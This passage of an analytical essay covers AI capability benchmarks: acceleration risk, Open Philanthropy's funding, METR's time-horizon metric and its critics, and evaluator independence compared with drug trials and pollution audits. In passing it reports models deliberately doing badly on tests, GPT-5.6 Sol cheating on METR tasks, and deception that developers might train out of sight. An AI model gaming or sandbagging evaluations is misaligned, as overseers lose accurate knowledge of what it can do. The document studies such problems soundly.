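Now suppose the developer has a private copy of the test, with 250 problems, and runs it before and after each change. At a success rate of about 25%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so chance often hides a one-point effect. The score would move in the right direction only about 60% of the time. But if the developer keeps every change that seems to help, it keeps 30 of the 50 good ones and 20 of the 50 bad ones, for a real gain of 10 points, compared with 50 if the test were perfectly precise.

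Real changes interact, and developers have other tests to guide them, so the benefit of one more benchmark would be smaller than in the example. However, the example also leaves out some of what engineers learn from private runs. They can read the failed attempts to see what went wrong, and can stop an unpromising experiment before it has used much computing power. A published score arrives after most of this work is over, and regulators and competitors see it at the same time as the developer.

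A benchmark that anyone can download therefore gives every developer this kind of help, while a private copy held by one developer, such as OpenAI's copy of FrontierMath, helps only that developer. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by keeping the tasks private, running each new model itself and publishing only the score. Open Philanthropy's webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, say that withholding a benchmark can sometimes reduce the risk of acceleration. But outsiders then can't check the questions, and developers can still write similar tasks.

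Some of what Open Philanthropy asked for made its benchmarks less useful for hill-climbing. It was willing to fund tests with only ten or twenty tasks, tasks that cost thousands of dollars to run, and tasks that needed human graders. Few developers would want to repeat such a test after every small change to a model.

But it also wanted scores to rise gradually, for instance by giving partial credit for unfinished work. This makes a benchmark better at giving early warning, because a score that jumps from 5% to 60% between two models gives no early warning. It also makes hill-climbing and reinforcement learning easier, because even a model that never completes a task gets a signal when it comes closer. Both effects come from the same gradual scoring, so a benchmark's maker can't separate them by changing the scoring and can only restrict who runs the test.

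### The case for measuring anyway

Christiano mainly argued that people who underestimate AI will take too few precautions. A developer that thinks its model is harmless won't spend much to prevent its theft. Even a careful developer may rely on a safeguard that its model can defeat, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano also expected governments to respond to evidence about what AI can do, unless a serious incident forced them to act first.

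He thought outsiders would benefit most. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so they learn relatively little from a published result, but legislators don't have that experience. This is a good answer to the worry that publishing scores helps developers and regulators equally, but it doesn't justify giving developers a copy of the test.

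Measurement is also necessary for if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take some precaution if its model reaches a certain level of capability, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. Such commitments let people agree on a policy now even if they disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, because someone who thinks it is decades away loses little by accepting a rule that would apply only if it arrived.

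Developers would probably build many of the tests anyway. They already use private ones, so they may learn little from a public benchmark, while everyone else learns a good deal. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter argued that the main consideration should be whether the work would happen anyway. Testing an agent that others are about to build is clearly worthwhile, but building a better one that nobody would otherwise have tried may not be. OpenAI's own coding and research benchmarks support the claim that developers will write tests on their own. But if they will, there is less reason for a charity to fund the tests, unless its version is more independent or its results are more public than the developer's would have been.

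Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times greater than the harm from acceleration. He called this a "wild guess", and he had an interest in the conclusion because he had helped to set up ARC Evals. He replied that he had supported the project because he already believed in its benefits. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

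Christiano also argued that time lost now might be partly regained later. If developers make the easy improvements to agents today, fewer will remain for when AI is more dangerous and time to prepare is more valuable. Let c be the number of days regained later for each day lost to acceleration now, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect of one day's acceleration, measured in present days, is cv − 1. He guessed that c was about 0.5 and v about 2, which gives a net effect of zero. But he considered any value of c from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, so even with v fixed at 2 the net effect could range from −1 to +0.8. He thought v might be much higher, which would make acceleration look better.

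This part of Christiano's case is weaker now. It assumed that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models but far less on agents, which left many easy improvements to make. He noted that less of the time lost to acceleration is regained later in areas where investment is already high. Agents are now among the main products of the largest developers, so by his reasoning, acceleration loses more time overall today than it did in 2023.

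Christiano had also hoped that agents would work in steps that people could read and check. Habryka instead expected developers to train agents by trial and error in complicated environments, which would make them harder to supervise. The trade in training environments, which Mechanize joined in 2025, looks more like what Habryka predicted. But Habryka still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano said that his argument for sharing it did not depend on liking agents.

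### False reassurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who answered "no idea". He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give people a false sense of security because they didn't measure the real problems. He wrote that even an accurate warning might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to one. Developers might just train their models until the warnings disappeared. He would have preferred immediate hard limits on AI capabilities. Tests could help enforce those limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

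Better tests can address part of this. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, but it may also mean that the testers used a poor scaffold or that the model deliberately did badly. The 2025 call covered research on both of these possibilities, as well as tests that could "rule in" a risk, where a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Many earlier tests were too easy for that. It was fairly reassuring if a model failed one, but a model could pass without being dangerous.

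Better tests may make the missing plan more likely, though they can't provide it. Officials who think AI will never matter much have no reason to prepare for it, and test results might change some of their minds. Soares accepted that people need to see what AI can do, and that measurement helps if done well. His objection is therefore a better argument for deciding how to respond to a high score before running the test than for not running it.

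Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, supported evaluations but worried that people would learn to ignore alarming results if companies kept releasing models despite them and no disaster followed. When he wrote, no country required a model to achieve particular test results before its release. He also thought that companies could benefit from alarming findings, since a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. He proposed ending each evaluation with a recommendation on whether to release the model, and saying whether the finding concerned that model or the general direction of progress. That would let critics check later whether the evaluators had raised a false alarm.

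Leicht identified a further conflict of interest on the funders' side. The same donors often pay both evaluators and policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Funding both is not improper, but opponents can present it as a group lobbying for its own income. The donors could reduce suspicion by publishing both sets of grants together.

Some people who want to ban superintelligent AI have since gone further and argued that evaluations do more harm than good. They say that testing a model makes sense only if a bad result can stop its release, and they know of no outside evaluation that has forced a company to hold back a model. They also believe that evaluations have drawn money and people away from campaigning for laws. Above all, they object that the current system lets companies continue until somebody proves a model dangerous, instead of requiring them to prove it safe.

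Others reply that relevant laws now exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped bring some of them about. It is also easier for lawmakers to require an existing test than to invent one. Neither reply shows that the laws are strong enough, or that outside tests have changed many decisions. The burden-of-proof argument is persuasive as a view of what the law should require, but it isn't much of an argument against building tests. A company that had to prove its model safe would need good tests, and a regulator would need people who could judge the proof. Nobody has established what the donors and researchers would have done otherwise, so we don't know whether evaluations took resources from campaigning.

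### No study isolates the effect

No available study isolates how much a benchmark speeds up AI progress. Cotra's survey recorded what 30 people believed, and neither it nor Christiano's estimate measured the effect. Good evidence shows that developers pay attention to benchmarks and that scores rise after publication, but scores would also rise if models were getting better at everything.

Hendrycks's MATH benchmark shows how hard it is to tell whether measuring a capability speeds it up. In 2021, when the best models scored about 5%, professional forecasters expected no model to pass 50% until 2025. One did in mid-2022. The benchmark might have sped up the work by drawing attention to mathematics, but the models that passed 50% had not been tuned specifically for the test, which suggests that broader improvements accounted for much of the gain.

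An experiment could separate the two explanations. A funder might commission 20 benchmarks on different subjects, publish ten chosen at random and keep the rest secret. An evaluator would then test new models on all 20 subjects for several years, using secret questions even for the published subjects so that leaked answers couldn't affect the comparison. If models improved faster in the published subjects, the benchmarks probably steered development. That wouldn't show that AI as a whole had advanced faster, because developers might have moved effort away from other subjects. Twenty benchmarks may also be too few to detect a small effect, and keeping ten secret would give up some of the public benefit that justified paying for them.

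The evidence of benefits isn't much better. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, told Cotra in an interview that METR's evaluations had become very widely read in policy circles. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the evaluations changed any decisions. To show that a benchmark reduced risk, its supporters would need to find a law, a safeguard or a delayed release that depended on its results.

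Without such evidence, a safety organisation has to judge each benchmark by its likely uses. Another benchmark in a subject developers already test heavily will probably do little to speed up capabilities, but it may not teach the public much either. The risk is greater when a benchmark shows that a neglected and profitable task is within reach, especially if developers can download it and score themselves cheaply.

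### What the programme paid for

*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced the programme that November. The main call offered $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks that measured how close agents were to doing important real-world work. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted to know whether agents could replace people in common professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research, including AI research. The hardest tasks were meant to take a human expert at least several hours, so that a high score would impress a sceptic. A low score was meant to reassure people who expected a catastrophe soon. Cotra acknowledged the acceleration argument and linked to the survey.

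Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024, after making $25 million in grants. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, reports that a companion call for other research on the effects of language models closed after $2 million in grants, part of which paid for an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic impact.

Several of the benchmark grants paid for tests of hacking. The largest, $2,937,000, went to Stanford University, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. New York University received $2,077,350 for a test of cyber operations, according to Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. A project led by the computer scientist Daniel Kang received $800,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*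 lists another $265,000 for him in 2025. These four grants total about $6.1 million, nearly four times what the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon projects received.

Tests of hacking are easier to defend as safety work than tests of office work. Jonathan Uesato made a similar point in his survey response, where he supported Cotra's plan but was even more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations because they are easier to interpret and do less to advance AI in general. These evaluations still carry some risk, since a developer that sells security software may want its model to be good at finding weaknesses.

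Governments used some of the programme's benchmarks. The British and American AI safety institutes ran Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. This is the best evidence that the programme did what Cotra had hoped, but it shows only that testers found the benchmarks useful, not that the scores affected either release. LAB-Bench was also becoming outdated quickly. By early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of its five categories.

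In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered $200,000 to $5 million per project. It set a narrower scope for benchmarks, asking for tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as hacking, evading human oversight and carrying out AI research. It preferred tests of specific dangers to tests of general skills, so a test of hacking would rank above a test of programming. Benchmarks were supposed to include private questions, and their makers were supposed to compare scores on the private and public ones. Open Philanthropy also offered money for research into how tests work and for better ways to give outside evaluators access to models.

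Among its smaller requests, Open Philanthropy asked for guidance on how to avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", so it was still concerned about acceleration. The problem is most serious for AI research, one of the abilities it most wanted to test. A test of that ability, like OpenAI's PaperBench, gives warning of progress but also gives developers a score to improve, and Open Philanthropy noted in the call that they have strong economic incentives to improve the ability. It could have required the makers of those tests to keep the tasks private and run them on developers' models themselves. It asked only that they withhold a representative set of the tasks, which protects the scores from contamination but leaves developers free to practise on the rest.

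## METR and the paid evaluators: testing with and without the developers' money

METR, the Berkeley nonprofit whose tasks Open Philanthropy held up as an example for its benchmark grants, takes no payment from the companies whose models it tests. It studies AI agents to find out whether their developers might lose control of them. But its best-known work is the time horizon, a measure of capability that forecasters use to predict when AI will automate research. Developers pay two other evaluators, Apollo Research and Irregular, to test models. METR avoids that conflict of interest, but it still needs the developers' permission to examine unreleased models and to publish what it learns from them.

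### From human hours to a time horizon

A benchmark score of 40% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, proposed a measure that people could relate to their own work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

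1. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours. For tasks without a reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.
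2. It gives the model a scaffold, fixes avoidable failures on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. That makes about 1,000 runs.
3. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and reviewers decide how to score them.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which success falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

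Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the last step as a regression on the logarithm of human time. If t is the human time for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the horizon and b controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The software finds the h and b that best fit the results on all the tasks.

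Suppose an invented model completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The even-odds point lies midway between them on a logarithmic scale, at two hours, which is four times 30 minutes and a quarter of eight hours. In this example b is 1, so the odds halve each time the task doubles in length:

| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success |
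|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The same curve gives the model an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes, so it can't be relied on to finish two-hour jobs. The two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

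### The latest estimates and METR's warning

The 2025 paper estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the usual figure for the doubling time was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

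The estimates for individual models have become much less certain. The figures below come from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's note on the method's limits (2026), and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 4.7 |
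| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 13 |

METR had tried to prevent this. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, which is still very few (METR, 2026). Suppose all 31 took exactly eight hours and a model solved 28 of them. With b equal to 1, as in the example above, its horizon would be about 75 hours. If it failed one more task, the estimate would drop to 54 hours. With 28 successes and b equal to 2, the estimate would be only 24 hours. Without enough tasks that the model fails, the data provide little basis for choosing between these estimates.

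METR's David Rein said of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

Choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A larger problem arose in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on the tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lower figure is more useful to someone deciding what work to give the model, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model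 might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

In November 2026 METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored them found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results are a useful correction to the chart, whose exponential curve alone could suggest that AI was about to take over METR's own work.

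Outside statisticians have found a different problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed most of this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached four minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached 40. The chart probably exaggerates progress in those years, and the later gains were harder to achieve than they look.

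### How the chart left safety research

METR publishes capability results to give people early warning. It argues that those in charge might not see a danger coming, and that events could move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious. Its policy is to publish a horizon whenever a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. This limits its freedom to withhold an awkward result, but METR still chooses which models to measure. After its May 2026 update, the chart had no estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

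Publishing time horizons carries the general risk of accelerating AI development that Christiano and Cotra weighed in 2023. But the time horizon is poorly suited to hill-climbing, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and keeps some of its tasks private. The chart seems more likely to affect development by persuading people that AI is improving quickly.

METR's research has persuaded forecasters. METR's *Why donate?* tells prospective donors that the research is "now central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts". In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. He also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said it was how many people first encountered the idea that AI would matter greatly.

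Forecasts based on the chart can differ by years. METR's researchers have used a horizon of 167 hours, one month of human work, as a milestone. From Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours in February 2026, models would reach that milestone in 15 months if horizons double every four months, and in 27 months if they double every seven. Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon widens the range further. With a four-month doubling time, models would reach the milestone in five months if its horizon was 66 hours, and in 20 months if it was five hours.

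Growth may also speed up as AI improves, and the AI Futures Project's model allows for that. In a note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors writes that changing a single assumption about this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The author stands by the long-run trend but thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. Companies and journalists give such differences a lot of attention because new models are news.

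The evidence about investors is thinner. Witkin reports that businesspeople repeatedly share the chart, but that doesn't show that it changed what they bought. On 5 November 2026, METR released a study estimating that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. METR meant the finding as a warning, but a prospective shareholder could read it as good news.

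Anthropic's response also shows how a developer can use an outside evaluation, even one with an alarming result, to support its own position. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's policy on safe development, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the work illustrated the value of independent evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. Anthropic's use of the finding does not make it less reliable.

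### What the critics say

Witkin mainly complains that the tasks are unrealistic. Computers score them, none involves working with other people or AI agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. Witkin argues that METR was less open about how long people took to do the tasks, and he says those times came from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

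METR's contractors have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They aren't a random sample of programmers, but they don't need to be if METR wants to compare AI with skilled people. A better objection is that METR has few human completion times for each task. METR replies that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so even sizeable errors would have little effect on the long-run trend. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, that would add only one doubling. But the whole error would fall in the most recent part of the chart, where people are looking for acceleration. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this problem, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times.

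*How to game the METR plot* adds that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential trend. This is overstated, because a model that solved many additional tasks, or no additional tasks, would still depart from the trend. The paper is right that a few tasks can have a large effect at the top of the range.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks AI can handle. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast. This is consistent with METR's earlier research, in which AI agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead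 of running automatic tests. Performance also varies by subject, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

These are strong reasons not to read the time horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office. But Naam's alternative depends on figures that developers choose to release about themselves, and he complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data. METR's tasks are artificial, but METR can give the same tasks to every company's model.

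The lack of realism is also hard to fix. Developers train their models on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, so a test has to be more realistic than the developers' own training environments to avoid overstating the models' abilities, according to METR's note. That is difficult for a nonprofit with a few dozen researchers.

Other critics object more to METR's hiring than to its statistics. In an online discussion, some argued that it had hired people the AI safety community could have used elsewhere, including on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, replied that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time in technical safety research before joining. A critic then listed 14 people, including Barnes, who had spent years in or around AI safety. Barnes conceded that her first wording was an overstatement,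 but said she had counted only full-time technical jobs, which excluded most people on the list because they had come from universities, grant-making or policy. She contrasted METR with Anthropic, naming about 30 experienced safety researchers there.

Her reply is a good answer to the claim that METR emptied the alignment teams, but it doesn't address the view that organisers and good communicators, several of whom METR has hired, are scarcer than technical researchers. METR says it competes with the developers for staff, so some of its employees might otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether its hiring did much harm to alignment research depends on what these people would have done instead, and a list of their former jobs doesn't show that.

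### Who pays METR

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme based at the conference organisation TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The British government's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

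METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" cover employees who put shares into a charitable fund and later tell the fund where to send the money. METR used to be open to gifts from individual employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The newer rule is easier to check, but it costs METR more now that Anthropic's staff hold publicly traded shares that many of them plan to give away.

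In the published summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any remaining ones in the reports they affect. METR's *Featured Research* labels each risk assessment as either a partnership or work without company involvement, and states that METR accepts no compensation for any of them.

METR does accept what it describes as a "significant" amount of free model use, from companies that have included Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It uses this for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the benefit goes beyond testing the donors' models. By the standard that Adan and colleagues applied to African evaluators, METR has only partial control of its resources. It could reduce this concern by publishing the market value of what each company gives.

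Losing free use of developers' models would hurt METR, but it could use donations to pay for some of that use. If a run cost $10 on average, the 1,000 runs of a time-horizon evaluation would cost $10,000. But METR can't buy access to a developer's unreleased models, internal data or staff from anyone else.

People also move between METR and the developers. The original time-horizon paper lists an Anthropic affiliation for at least one author, with a note that the work was done at METR. A researcher who may apply to a developer next year has some reason to stay on good terms with it, regardless of any rule about donations.

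### What the companies still control

By September 2026 METR had listed 22 risk assessments, 19 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three, done without company involvement, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these models, and METR can test a downloadable model without its developer's approval. METR can also buy access to a commercial model after release, but that is too late to influence the decision to release it.

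The terms of METR's partnerships have changed considerably since it began:

| Work | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company approved the release of its non-public evidence and could leave without an announcement |
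| Study of Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions on risk |

METR has said that its 2023 work should not be called an audit. The tests were informal trials, with no formal agreement that they would inform a decision to release a model. The 2025 arrangement let METR publish but gave OpenAI a veto. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, as its policy requires. The disclosure gives readers a reason to be cautious, but it does not show what, if anything, OpenAI changed.

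For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that it first wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what evidence became public. METR acknowledges that its working relationships with the companies shaped the exercise, and that a company could withdraw without the public being told. This is a serious weakness, because if five companies had started and one had withdrawn after seeing its private report, readers would have seen the same four names and not known that the company with the most to hide was missing.

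There is still a case for letting companies withdraw confidentially. A company with no legal duty to take part may refuse to start if leaving would make headlines, and METR might then have had two participants instead of four. A compromise would be to publish how many companies began and finished without naming those that left, but with so few frontier developers, journalists would probably guess which ones they were.

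The study of Anthropic had better terms but, in one respect, a less satisfactory result. METR's staff had access to internal data and interviews for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, describes the agreement, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information and METR could say whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, since Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

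McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and METR would presumably share the second. But the same redaction can protect both the public and Anthropic's profits, and an outsider can't tell how much of the text Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. A second evaluator could read the full version under the same confidentiality terms and report whether it supports the conclusions.

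METR's estimate was rough. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives it as about a doubling in the rate of progress, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and NDTV reports that METR's team disagreed about some of it. One reason to trust METR here is that the result surprised its staff. According to thezvi, they had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

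METR's record provides some evidence that it doesn't soften its findings to keep its access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on. Three months later METR's researchers began their deepest investigation of Anthropic yet, so the company evidently did not punish METR for the criticism. After that investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

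Under METR's confidentiality rules, staff should base comments about developers only on public information and avoid sweeping judgements, such as that a certain company has nothing close to a particular ability, except in official statements. Any organisation with access to trade secrets would require most of this. But because of these rules, an employee worried by something in an unreleased model has to persuade METR to raise it, and METR may need the developer's approval to publish the evidence.

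### Evaluators that charge

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, takes the opposite view of payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they do in established industries. Apollo generally charges its clients, but it accepts no fee that depends on the outcome of its work, and no separate grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. It recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

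Charging developers for evaluations has some advantages. The client and the evaluator both know what they have exchanged, whereas free model use creates an obligation of uncertain size. Fees also let an evaluator grow without competing for charitable money, and they make developers pay to have their own products checked. Apollo's ban on side payments stops a company from paying a modest fee for a test and then adding a generous grant if it likes the result.

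The rule against outcome-based fees doesn't remove the pressure from future contracts. Few companies build frontier models, so a specialist evaluator may have only a handful of possible customers. If it had four equally large clients and one left after a bad report, it would lose a quarter of its income. If a developer stopped working with METR after a bad report, METR would lose access but could still pay its staff. Apollo could publish the share of its income that comes from its largest client so that readers can judge this pressure.

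Apollo says less about publication and ownership. It treats each new project as highly confidential by default, requires a case for sharing it more widely, and redacts sensitive information. These practices are meant to keep dangerous research from spreading, but the published norms do not specify whether a client can block a report or who owns the tests Apollo writes for it. Apollo also promises to communicate its findings truthfully, but that promise applies only to what it publishes.

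A developer that owns the tasks can also run them on every later version of its model after the evaluator has finished, as OpenAI could with FrontierMath. If the tasks test for deception, this might let the developer train away the behaviour they detect while leaving the underlying tendency in place. If the evaluator keeps the tasks and reuses them on the next model, the second result will be more informative.

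The same applies to Irregular, a commercial security company whose tests for developers measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. Meta and Google named Irregular's tests in connection with incidents in 2026. Anyone relying on a paid hacking test needs to know whether the developer had practised on the tasks beforehand and whether the evaluator could have published a bad result. An evaluator can answer both questions in a few lines at the start of its report without revealing the tasks or its fee.

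## What paid testing does in other fields, and the independence rules for AI evaluators

Disclosing a conflict of interest at the top of a report informs readers but doesn't remove the conflict. Researchers in medicine and environmental regulation have measured how much bias remains when everyone knows who paid. Their results support changing who chooses, pays and checks the tester, and several groups now propose such rules for AI.

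### Drug trials with a known sponsor

*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in industry-funded studies.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% range |
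|---|---|---|
| Results favour the treatment | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

The first ratio implies that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a treatment, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show anything.

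The bias in industry studies probably enters through choices that a checklist of methods misses, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose, and which trials to publish. Careless methods don't explain it, because the industry studies did as well as the others on randomisation and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. In an extreme case, Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90% of company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other favoured the sponsor's drug overall, so which drug looked better usually depended on which company had paid for the trial.

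Disclosure helps in part, because a reader who knows the sponsor can check whether an enthusiastic conclusion matches the results. But the reader can't correct results that come from a badly chosen comparison or see a trial that the company never published. Lundh and colleagues could sort the studies only because they knew who had paid for them, so the bias they measured remained even though the sponsors were known.

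Nobody assigned sponsors at random to the trials in the review, and companies may pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. Some of the 27% may therefore reflect good choices about which drugs to test.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, avoided that problem. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. For two years those factories had a different system:

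1. The experimenters assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set above the going rate so that it would cover proper measurements.
3. Technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

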